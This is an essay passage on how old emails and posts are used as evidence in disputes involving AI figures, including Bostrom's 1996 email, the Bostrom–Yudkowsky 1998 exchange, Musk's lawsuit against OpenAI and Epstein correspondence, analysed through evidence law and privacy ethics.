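Another exception covers statements about the speaker's "then-existing" state of mind. Under it, a lawyer could offer the email to show what Bostrom believed in August 1996, but not to show that the belief was true. As the words "then-existing" suggest, a statement of belief is direct evidence only of what the person believed when they made it. A jury would need other evidence to infer what Bostrom believed in 2023.

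#### Completeness

When one side presents part of a statement, Rule 106 lets the other side insist on any other part, or any other statement, that the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time. Capra and Richter (2020) explain why with the example of a defendant who admits buying the murder weapon but adds that he sold it months before the murder. If the prosecution presents only the first half, the jury will assume he still had the gun.

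Bostrom could use this rule against anyone who quoted the sentence alone. He could have the jury read his explanation about average IQ, his admission that he might be wrong and his denial that he disliked black people, which would make him look less hateful. But if he presented the 1996 email by itself, as he did on his website, his opponents could use the same rule to argue that fairness required the later messages in which he defended it, and those would make him look more stubborn.

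#### Character and prejudice

In American courts, Rule 404 bars lawyers from using someone's past conduct to show his character and then arguing that he must have acted the same way on another occasion. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 404* (2015) quote a California commission's warning that such evidence is "of slight probative value and may be very prejudicial". It tempts jurors to punish someone for his character instead of deciding what happened.

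Some critics argue that Bostrom wrote a racist email, is therefore a racist, and so must have meant something racist by "dysgenic". The rule against character evidence forbids this kind of reasoning, but it allows past conduct as evidence of motive, intent or knowledge. For example, the email shows that Bostrom knew how people reacted to claims about race and intelligence, so he could hardly plead ignorance if he made a similar claim later.

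The rules are different when character is itself in dispute. If Bostrom sued someone for calling him a racist, and the defendant argued that it was true, Rule 405 would let both sides offer specific examples of his conduct. The defendant could present the email, and Bostrom could present his published rejections of racism. Much of the public argument in 2023 resembled this imaginary libel case more than a trial about any particular paper, which is one reason people could not simply dismiss citing the email as an attack on his character.

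Under Rule 403, a judge may still exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A judge would probably let the jury read the sentence, since it is the best evidence of what Bostrom believed in 1996. But they might black out the slur, which adds almost nothing about his beliefs and could make jurors too angry to consider the rest.

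## Whether it is fair to search archives for damaging posts

An old email can be relevant evidence even if nobody should have gone looking for it. Bostrom clearly thought nobody should have. He complained that somebody was "digging through the archives" for embarrassing material, and he wished the whole list forgotten. But the archive was a public website, and Torres didn't need permission to read it. The disagreement is about how public a post is when almost nobody has read it for 26 years.

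### Readers Bostrom did not have in mind

For *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2010) asked Twitter users on the site whom they imagined reading their tweets, and got 226 responses from 181 people. Some pictured friends or fans, some said they wrote only for themselves, and others pictured an ideal reader, who was often much like the writer. The researchers did not seek a representative sample, so the answers can't show how common each attitude was. The paper is more useful for its description of "context collapse", the flattening of separate audiences into one. People talk differently at a job interview and at dinner with a partner, but on Twitter the employer and the partner may read the same words.

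Marwick and boyd contrast Twitter with email, which usually goes to people the sender has chosen. A mailing list like Bostrom's falls between the two, since his message went to several hundred subscribers and a public archive. Marwick and boyd also observe that people may act as if their audience is limited even when they know it is potentially limitless. That fits the 1996 email well, because Bostrom expected many people on the list to enjoy blunt talk and wrote for them rather than for the people "out there".

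However, Bostrom misjudged some of the list's own readers, as Marr's and Moulton's replies showed long before any outsider saw the email. Context collapse also does not determine who is at fault. If a guest at a private dinner records a politician insulting voters and the recording gets out, the remark reaches people it was not meant for, but the voters may still be better off knowing.

The media researchers Petter Bae Brandtzaeg and Marika Lüders have extended the idea to time with the term "time collapse". They studied young people on Facebook and argue that social media can blur the boundary between past and present, which makes it harder for people to manage an identity that is still developing. Sarmiento et al. (2024), whose research included teenagers, also list a distortion of time alongside the flattening of audiences.

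This fits Bostrom's case less closely, because Facebook keeps old posts on the same profile as new ones, while his email was on an obscure website with its date at the top. Still, people reading the email in 2023 thought of Bostrom as an Oxford professor, though he had written it as a student. A writer can correct for this in half a sentence, as Torres did at the start of the Truthdig article by giving the year and describing the author as a 23-year-old graduate student. Vice dated the email to the mid-1990s but did not mention that Bostrom was a student.

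### Whether the email went where it should not have

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, rejects the argument that anything public is fair game. She was writing about the monitoring of people in public, for example by closed-circuit television. In her view, every setting has norms about what people may reveal there and where the information may go next. Someone who breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. She calls respect for these norms "contextual integrity". Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook on social research, gives the example of medical records. Many patients would not mind if their doctor shared their records with another doctor, but they would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

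Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, explains how to apply the theory. A flow of information has five features: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the norms that govern its transfer. If the setting is too new to have its own norms, one borrows them from an older setting that resembles it. A flow that breaks the norms is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves wider moral and political values or the purposes of the setting.

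In the case of the 1996 email, the person is Bostrom and the information is his opinion about race and intelligence. The recipients changed from a few hundred enthusiasts to the general public. People dispute which norms applied. Torres broke none of the list's written rules, which allowed forwarding and mentioned the archive, but the unwritten norms are less clear. Quoting the email was normal if the list was like a club newsletter, which libraries keep and historians quote, but if it was like talk in a pub, printing a stranger's remark decades later looks like a betrayal.

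Bostrom evidently sees the list as something like a pub, since he remembers it as a place for "freewheeling conversations about wild ideas". It was more like a newsletter, because subscribers sent written remarks to hundreds of people who could keep them, though a newsletter also has an editor, who would probably have cut Bostrom's sentence.

Diamantis cites several scholars who object that contextual integrity gives no determinate answers. This case supports their objection, because the choice of comparison largely determines whether the flow of information is suspect. Diamantis fears that companies with good lawyers would exploit this looseness in court against individuals.

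The list existed so that people could discuss strange ideas freely. If critics routinely publish the worst of what they find in old archives, people writing on similar lists today will become more guarded. This harm has to be weighed against the public's interest in knowing about people with influence.

### Whose posts are worth searching

People have reason to read Bostrom's old posts mainly because he became influential. He helped found a field, donors gave his institute millions of pounds, and his ideas spread among people with far more money than that. Vice pointed out that Elon Musk had called longtermism a "close match" to his own philosophy. When a thinker's ideas guide large donations and may guide policy, the people affected can reasonably ask where the ideas came from, and the Extropians list is an important source on that.

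This reason does not apply to everyone in the archive. Torres quoted Den Otter by name to show what the list was like, but did not suggest that Den Otter had any influence on longtermism. The quotation would have shown this just as well without the name. Most of the list's roughly 2,000 authors never became influential, and it is hard to see what the public would gain from searching for their worst remarks.

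According to Diamantis, supporters of contextual integrity want limits on access to computerised records, even when those records are already public. A file that visitors must request from a clerk exposes people much less than the same file in a searchable database. The Extropians archive has changed in a similar way, since anyone can now look up everything a subscriber wrote.

But a search can help the person who wrote the posts as well as his critics. The archive that kept Bostrom's email also kept Musick's messages, so readers can see what Bostrom was answering. If he apologised on the list within 24 hours, that message is probably there too, and it would be the best proof of his apology. He would have lost that proof if all the posts had been "buried and forgotten", as he wished.

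### Whether the searcher's motive matters

Torres wrote in Truthdig that they had found the email by accident, while Bostrom suspected a deliberate search. Both may be partly right. Torres was already writing about longtermism and eugenics, so they would have noticed such a message even if they had opened the archive for another reason.

A searcher's motive makes no difference to whether Bostrom wrote the email or meant it, but it does affect what the searcher chooses to show. A hostile searcher has a reason to stop at the damaging line, just as a friend has a reason to leave it out. Readers who distrust Torres should therefore look for what is missing from the account, which they can do without doubting that the email is genuine.

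Torres said of racist and eugenic attitudes among longtermists that "once you start looking for instances, they begin to appear everywhere," and offered this as evidence of how common the attitudes were. But because of selection effects, a determined searcher would have the same experience with almost any large body of writing.

It is fair to consider motive when judging the searcher. Someone who publishes an old post to inform the public behaves better than someone who publishes the same post to ruin a rival. Torres has a quarrel with longtermists but told readers so, writing that they had once been a longtermist and deeply regretted it.

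### Criticism of Torres's accuracy

Whether a search is fair depends heavily on what the searcher leaves out, so Torres's earlier work is relevant. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021), Avital Balwit replied to two of Torres's essays and accused Torres of selective quotation. She said that she did not want to deter criticism and that some critical articles had sharpened her own views. In her example, Torres quoted a sentence in which Bostrom ranked the reduction of existential risk first, second, third and fourth among priorities. Torres left out how the sentence starts, "For standard utilitarians", which limits the claim to people who think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall.

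Balwit is right about this sentence. Without its opening words, it reads as if Bostrom is telling everyone what to put first. Torres could reply that Bostrom did recommend something similar in "Existential Risks", which proposes, as a rule of thumb, maximising the chance that humanity avoids existential disaster. The shortened quotation was unfair, but Bostrom did have the concern it suggests.

Haydn Belfield, who worked at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was gentler. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, also from 2021, he called Torres's short book insightful as well as polemical and accepted many of its criticisms of Bostrom. He objected that Torres had paid too little attention to later longtermists, such as Toby Ord, who had restated longtermism so that it no longer depended on Bostrom's more unusual assumptions. One of these was total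 utilitarianism, which holds that a future with more happy people is better simply because there are more of them.

By 2023 Torres was also quoting the later writers. In Truthdig, Torres cited Ord's view that keeping humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy", and argued that transhumanism had survived in the newer versions of longtermism. This is a reasonable answer to Belfield about transhumanism, but not about total utilitarianism, which Ord's case for reducing existential risk does not require.

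The Truthdig article has some of the faults Balwit complained of. Torres attributed a claim about genes to the 1996 email that it does not contain, and left out Bostrom's reasons for not worrying about "dysgenic" pressures. A much shorter Vice article did report that Bostrom thought the trend might not last and that genetic engineering might offset it. Torres also made a smaller error, quoting a line on Bostrom's website about distractions from "what's important" and misquoting it a sentence later as "what's really important".

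But Torres did print Bostrom's admission that he might be wrong about the facts and his denial that he disliked black people. A writer who only wanted to make Bostrom look bad would have cut both. On this evidence, readers can rely on the documents Torres finds but should check Torres's summaries against them.

### What researchers' guidelines and the law allow

The Association of Internet Researchers published its first ethics guidelines in 2002. ReStore, a British collection of guidance on research methods, explains how they apply to old messages. Researchers may have a greater duty to protect people who believed they were writing in private, and a lesser duty if the archive is publicly accessible and people were acting in public, such as by emailing a large list. By this standard, the Extropians' private digests from 1993 need more care than the 1996 email. ReStore adds that discussion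 lists are a complicated case. A subscriber who missed the August 1996 announcements might well have thought the list was still private.

The association says its 2019 revision extended the guidelines to big data, AI and every stage of a research project. Other researchers want more protection for people who post in public. Williams, Burnap and colleagues argue in *Users' View of Ethics in Social Media Research* that a site's terms and conditions do not settle what is ethical, and that researchers should put users' expectations, safety and privacy rights first.

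This advice is all for scholars, who can often protect people by leaving out their names. Torres was writing journalism about a prominent man, and an anonymous version would have been pointless. The advice is more useful for the lesser-known subscribers, though leaving out their names only partly protects them when anyone can search for the quoted words.

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. They can ask whoever holds personal data about them to delete it, for instance because it is no longer needed. Britain kept a version of the article after leaving the European Union, so Bostrom could have tried to use it from Oxford.

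If Bostrom had invoked the right to erasure, he would have run into its exceptions. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* that the right does not apply where someone needs the data to exercise freedom of expression and information, or for archiving in the public interest or historical research. The British version of the right, in *Rights of the data subject*, has the same exceptions. A journalist who quoted the email could appeal to freedom of expression, and Bostrom's prominence would help the journalist's case.

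The exception for archives is narrower. It applies only if erasure would probably "render impossible or seriously impair" the archive's purpose, according to the regulation's text as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX. Deleting one message out of 130,000 would hardly do that, but if every subscriber removed their worst posts, historians would be left with a misleadingly polite record of the list. Someone who keeps old mail as a hobby might not qualify either, because the exception is for archiving in the public interest.

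A person can also ask a search engine to leave a page out of searches for their name. The page stays online, but fewer people find it. *Guidelines 5/2019* (2019), issued by European regulators, covers such requests, and it too makes an exception for freedom of expression. This remedy would suit an obscure subscriber whose foolish post is the top result for their name. It would have done little for Bostrom, because Torres already had the email.

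Erasure would not have worked well, because Bostrom's words survive in other people's replies and in separate copies of the archive, and a website owner outside Europe might not have to obey European law. After he put the message on his own website in January 2023, he could hardly have argued that people should forget it.

### Practices both sides could accept

People who dislike these searches and people who carry them out could still agree on how to publish what they find:

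1. Check that the post is genuine, and explain how.
2. Link to the whole thread, so that readers can see what the author was answering.
3. Report the replies and any apology or retraction.
4. Ask the author for comment before publishing.
5. State how many posts were searched.

Each of these practices helps critics, because an accusation is more convincing if readers can check it. Asking for comment is the riskiest for them. Torres lost the chance to publish first after asking Sandberg only whether the email was authentic. It is still worth the risk, because an author may have issued a retraction that the searcher missed.

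Bostrom himself could have supplied the number of posts, which would have been especially useful here because one bad message means less in a long record than in a short one.

| Practice | Torres's article | Bostrom's statement | Vice's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the post | Good: a participant confirmed it | Good: he admitted writing it | Good: Bostrom had published it |
| Show the thread | Poor: part of the email, without what he was answering | Fair: the whole email and the topic, but no link | Fair: most of the email and the topic |
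| Report replies and retractions | Fair: mentions that some objected, but not the apology he claims to have made in 1996 | Poor: claims that apology, but omits the objections and his week of defending the sentence | Fair: reports the claimed apology, but no replies |
| Ask the author | Unclear | Does not apply | Good: he did not respond |
| State the number of posts searched | Poor: no number | Poor: no number | Does not apply: Vice was reporting his disclosure |

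It is unclear whether Torres asked Bostrom about his email. Torres wrote to "everyone who participated in the email thread", which taken literally includes Bostrom, but does not mention approaching him or getting an answer.

Vice does best overall, though its job was the easiest because the email and the apology were already on Bostrom's website. It also made a mistake in his favour by reporting him as saying that differences in cognitive capacity are due to unequal education, nutrition and health care, when he had written only that these "sometimes" cause such differences.

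Neither Vice nor Torres checked Bostrom's claim that he had apologised within 24 hours, although the same public archive contained Marr's reply of 25 August 1996, which casts doubt on the claim.

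## Other old messages used in disputes about AI

The archive that held the 1996 email also contains posts that help Bostrom. In December 1998 he argued on the Extropians list with Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 19, about whether a superintelligent machine would behave well. More than 20 years later, people cited the exchange in a dispute over who first thought of a central idea in AI safety.

### Who doubted that clever machines would be good

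Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superintelligence soon and leave the moral questions to it. He reasoned that if something was objectively right, a mind far cleverer than any human would see this and act on it. Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness would become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. A machine might recognise what was good but have no motive to do it. He therefore wanted its makers to give it strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival.

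Bostrom's words survive in a reply Yudkowsky (1998) sent on 6 December, which called this plan "exactly the wrong answer". Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the makers chose the wrong values. For example, a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" might keep people alive for billions of years but forbid them even to relieve their boredom. He thought a small error at the start would either cancel out or grow, and he preferred a machine that looked for correct answers over one with a fixed set of them. Bostrom had also written that people should make sure superintelligences were kind to humans, whether or not this was moral, and Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be as immoral as torturing children to death.

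The next day Bostrom (1998) answered that a superintelligence could work out people's moral system even if they had never defined it, and could understand how they meant it to apply to particular cases. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry about rigid definitions. On 8 December another subscriber, John Clark, argued that nobody could control such a machine by hardwiring its actions, because nobody could outwit it. Bostrom replied that the trick was to choose its values wisely, so that it would not want to hurt anyone.

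In 2022 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum dismissed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky's ideas with an Oxford logo on them. Another member cited the 1998 exchange in reply, arguing that Bostrom was explaining to Yudkowsky an early version of what Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal.

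The posts support this well. Bostrom separated knowing what is good from caring about it, and Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the same view, rejected his conclusion. But in 1998 Bostrom was expressing a doubt about morality, which is narrower than a thesis about all goals. He was also not the first to have the thought, since the philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot move anyone to act. Yudkowsky deserves some credit too, because his story about the rigid definition describes a machine that follows a badly chosen goal literally, which AI safety researchers still worry about. The two men evidently learned from each other. A third Forum member had noticed that the book's chapter on how fast AI might improve itself used many terms from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson.

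Showing that someone had an idea by a certain date takes much less evidence than showing what he was usually like. A single dated message is enough, however many others the searcher read before finding it. Showing that nobody had the idea earlier is harder, since an older message may turn up in an archive that few people have searched. The Extropians' private posts from before 1996 would be an obvious place to look.

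Old posts also changed at least one person's mind in the same discussion. A defender of Yudkowsky had credited him with effective altruists' habit of putting probabilities on their predictions. Someone replied that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and about prediction markets in 1996. After reading threads from 1996 to 1999 and finding many familiar names, the defender conceded that much of this culture would have appeared without Yudkowsky, though he still thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to spread it.

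### Yudkowsky's failed predictions

That discussion was about a post by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*. By then Yudkowsky was writing that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had a history of dramatic and overconfident predictions, so people should not trust his estimate more than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

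Garfinkel took his examples from Yudkowsky's essays, web pages and debates rather than from mailing lists. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, able to build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and he thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse it. In 2001 he expected his own small team's AI to surpass humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel told readers that he had picked these examples because they were bad and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he should also have explained how he found them. He had formed his opinion while reading old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions, then used the cases that came to mind.

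One reader compared this to digging up someone's high-school essays. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide a new technology will soon kill everyone, help found an organisation to deal with it and spend years on the work. Garfinkel's argument is stronger. Yudkowsky's old predictions are about the same kind of thing as his present one, whereas a critic who wants to use Bostrom's 1996 email against his work on AI has to explain what race has to do with it. Still, Yudkowsky's mistakes about dates are only a reason to discount his confidence, and do not show how dangerous AI is. Another researcher objected that anyone who makes bold claims early in a new field will get some of them wrong, and that people with cleaner records have often just claimed less.

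Yudkowsky had disowned his early writing long before this. On his website, he tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'", whose opinions he does not share. The notice covers the 1998 posts and both of the predictions above. He does not explain there what was wrong with any particular opinion, but he has explained elsewhere, at length, why he was wrong to assume that a superintelligence would discover the right morality by itself. Bostrom never gave a comparable explanation of what was wrong with the sentence in his email.

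Garfinkel wanted to know whether Yudkowsky had learned anything from the predictions, but could not find a post in which he said so. Someone then pointed to an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky admits, defensively, that a "certain teenaged futurist" was plainly wrong, but adds that hardly anyone in 1999 put probabilities on forecasts. Another Forum member usefully distinguished opinions, which people can give up, from failed predictions, which stay on their record. People can still show that they now make predictions differently.

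Torres used the same predictions in October 2025 in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a Truthdig review of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Torres also added an older prediction from 1996, when Yudkowsky expected computers to overtake humanity in 2021, which he soon changed to 2025. Torres quoted "probably around 2008 or 2010" but left out the wider range just before it. Torres also wrote that Yudkowsky had predicted nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, but in the passage Garfinkel quoted, Yudkowsky thought the technology would arrive in 2010. Torres did not mention the notice on Yudkowsky's website.

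These faults matter less because Torres's review of the bestselling book relied mainly on recent interviews. In one of them, Yudkowsky said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared about each other and enjoyed life, though he denied that anyone faces this choice. He can't disown that remark as the view of his teenage self. Torres also agrees with him that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone. The failed predictions make Yudkowsky look unreliable at the start of the review, but they give little support to its main argument, which is about the future he wants.

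### A private email published by its recipient

Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with people in AI safety. In 2014 he wrote a private email about neoreaction, an online movement hostile to democracy and equality. He thought neoreactionaries produced a lot of rubbish but also a few valuable ideas. According to *The Scott Alexander Email* by segyges, the recipient published it in 2021 because he thought Alexander was being dishonest about his relationship to the movement.

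*The New York Times* had published a critical article about Alexander's blog that year. It noted that he had agreed with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, on one subject and that he had elsewhere mentioned Murray's views on race. Alexander replied in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the subject was poverty and that he had called Murray's views on race offensive. He accused the paper of implying that he shared them. Critics read the private email as evidence that he did give some credit to "human biodiversity" and its claims about race.

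The recipient was using the email to show that Alexander's public account of himself was misleading. When someone says one thing in public and another to a friend, the private version is often more candid, and here the two were only seven years apart. But this argument requires the email to be clear, and segyges thinks that parts of it are ambiguous and that even people who have read it often miss what it says. One defender also complained that a critic had listed neoreactionaries' worst beliefs as if Alexander had endorsed them all, when he had said he ignored most of what they wrote.

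No public archive holds the email, so readers cannot check it as they can check an Extropians post. A critic who later quoted it labelled it "alleged", asked publicly whether anyone could credibly deny that it was genuine, and wrote to Alexander, who declined to comment. His refusal makes it more likely that the email is real, since most people would deny writing a forged one, but readers cannot tell from it whether he still holds the opinions in the email. Forum members have kept asking why he does not disown it.

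Publishing the email was also a more serious breach of trust than quoting a post from a public list, because Alexander had written it to one person. The recipient may have been justified in publishing it if the public really was being misled about an influential writer, but he made that judgment himself, in the middle of a quarrel.

### The OpenAI founders in court

The most thorough examination of old messages in any dispute about AI took place in court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years as a nonprofit, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He accused the two men of turning OpenAI into a money-making business without telling him.

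In an American lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents. The Verge (2026) listed the exhibits as the court released them, including a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for an AI lab. Emails between Altman and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had already come out through the lawsuit, as had parts of Brockman's diary.

According to Fortune (2026), the judge and jury had to decide whether Altman's and Brockman's communications with Musk around OpenAI's founding had created a charitable trust, a binding commitment to use the money for a charitable purpose, and whether the two men had later broken it. These messages differed from the others in these disputes because, if Musk was right, the founders had made a binding promise in them, and the wording could decide their obligations. Bostrom's email, by contrast, was evidence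 of a belief, and people argued about what else followed from it.

In November 2017, Brockman wrote in his diary that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it was going to become a benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) a few months later. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) calls this the most damaging evidence against the company, and the judge cited it in January 2026 when she let the case go to trial. Brockman was writing for himself, so he had little reason to try to impress anyone. However, someone who writes in a diary that a plan would be dishonest may be talking himself out of it.

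OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company in 2017, provided he controlled it, and had left the board when the others refused. At the trial in Oakland, both sides could search the same correspondence and question the people who wrote it, whereas a leaked email usually gives readers the version of events that suits whoever leaked it. Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Musk all testified.

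The trial still did not settle what the founders had promised or whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose, though the lawsuit gave people far more to read on both questions. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict on 18 May and dismissed his claims.

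### Emails to Jeffrey Epstein

Several AI researchers wrote to the financier Jeffrey Epstein, who gave money to scientists and universities, including $850,000 to MIT between 2002 and 2017. He pleaded guilty in 2008 to procuring a child for prostitution, and he died in jail in 2019 after his arrest on federal sex-trafficking charges. A committee of the US House of Representatives released some of his files in November 2025. The Tech (2026) reports that the Justice Department released about three million more pages on 30 January 2026.

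One was Joscha Bach, who works on theories of mind and machine consciousness. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) describes his correspondence with Epstein as covering race, hierarchy, genetic engineering and the supposed usefulness of mass death. In an email of July 2016, eight years after Epstein's guilty plea, Bach (2016) thanked him for his support, apologised for having been "such an embarrassment today" and promised to spell out his argument. The email continued a conversation from earlier that day, and government releases of documents cannot include what the two men said in person.

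Bach also depended on Epstein for money. According to The Ink's *Epstein's mind concierge*, he eventually forwarded Epstein his rent bills of $6,500 a month. People sometimes write what a patron wants to hear, so the emails are weaker evidence of Bach's opinions than messages to friends would be. His dependence on Epstein is also a reason to criticise him, whatever he believed. In a public statement, Bach described Epstein as a man who distrusted peer review, made up his own models of the world and tested them on the best minds he could find. This description explains Epstein's interest in Bach better than the content of Bach's emails.

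Ben Goertzel, who works on artificial general intelligence, responded on 20 February 2026 with a video and an article. Fancy Comma's *Science in the Epstein files* (2026) quotes him as saying he had "nothing to do with" Epstein's crimes but had been a small part of Epstein's campaign to "wash his reputation". Goertzel said he had not known about the crimes and had gone to Epstein hoping to develop beneficial AI. He admitted that his contact had been useful to Epstein, which is more than Bach conceded in the passage The Ink quotes. Epstein's guilty plea was public from 2008, so how far ignorance excuses Goertzel depends on the date of each email.

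Byline Times used the emails to make a broader argument about the philosophy of Silicon Valley, and included Bostrom as part of "the same intellectual and institutional ecosystem". That is not evidence that he wrote to Epstein or agreed with Bach. The files are also so large that a few names in them show little about people who work on AI in general.

### What changed the outcome

| Messages | How they came out | What people used them to argue | The writers' answer | What followed |
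|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 1998 | A Forum member cited the public archive | That Bostrom had an important idea early | None needed | A stronger case for Bostrom's originality |
| Yudkowsky's early predictions | Critics quoted public writings | That he is overconfident | He had already disowned them | A dispute over how far to trust him |
| Alexander, 2014 | The recipient published a private email | That he was misleading the public | He declined to comment on whether it was genuine | Lasting suspicion |
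| OpenAI's founders, 2015–2017 | A lawsuit | That they broke a promise | They testified | Musk lost because he sued too late |
| Bach and Goertzel | Official releases | That they were too close to Epstein, or shared his ideas | Public statements | Criticism in the press |

How well readers could check a message depended largely on how it came out. Anyone can open the Extropians archive and read the whole discussion of December 1998. The OpenAI exhibits came out in a lawsuit, where each side's lawyers were trying to expose the other's mistakes. One side of a quarrel released Alexander's email, and the Epstein files contain written fragments of relationships conducted partly in person.

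How a message became public does not explain how much trouble its writer got into. Bostrom's email came from a public archive, the least objectionable source, yet he lost seven months of work to a suspension. His wording was much worse than anything in Yudkowsky's predictions. He also had an employer with the power to investigate him, while Alexander publishes his own blog and Yudkowsky works at an institute he helped to found. These are only a few cases, and all became public controversies, so they cannot show which factor usually matters more.

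Disowning a message before anyone complained about it helped the writer. After Yudkowsky did this, critics could still hold his predictions against him, but they could hardly claim to have exposed his secret views. Bostrom repudiated his email only when he expected someone else to publish it, so readers had to judge both the email and his motives for rejecting it. Alexander made no new statement that critics could pick apart or defenders could quote.

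The founders' messages came before a court because they concerned what OpenAI would do with people's money. An offensive remark can damage its author's reputation, but it rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. The age of the dispute decided Musk's case, because the law sets a deadline for such claims. No such rule applied to Bostrom's email, so the people arguing over it had to decide for themselves how much 26 years should matter.
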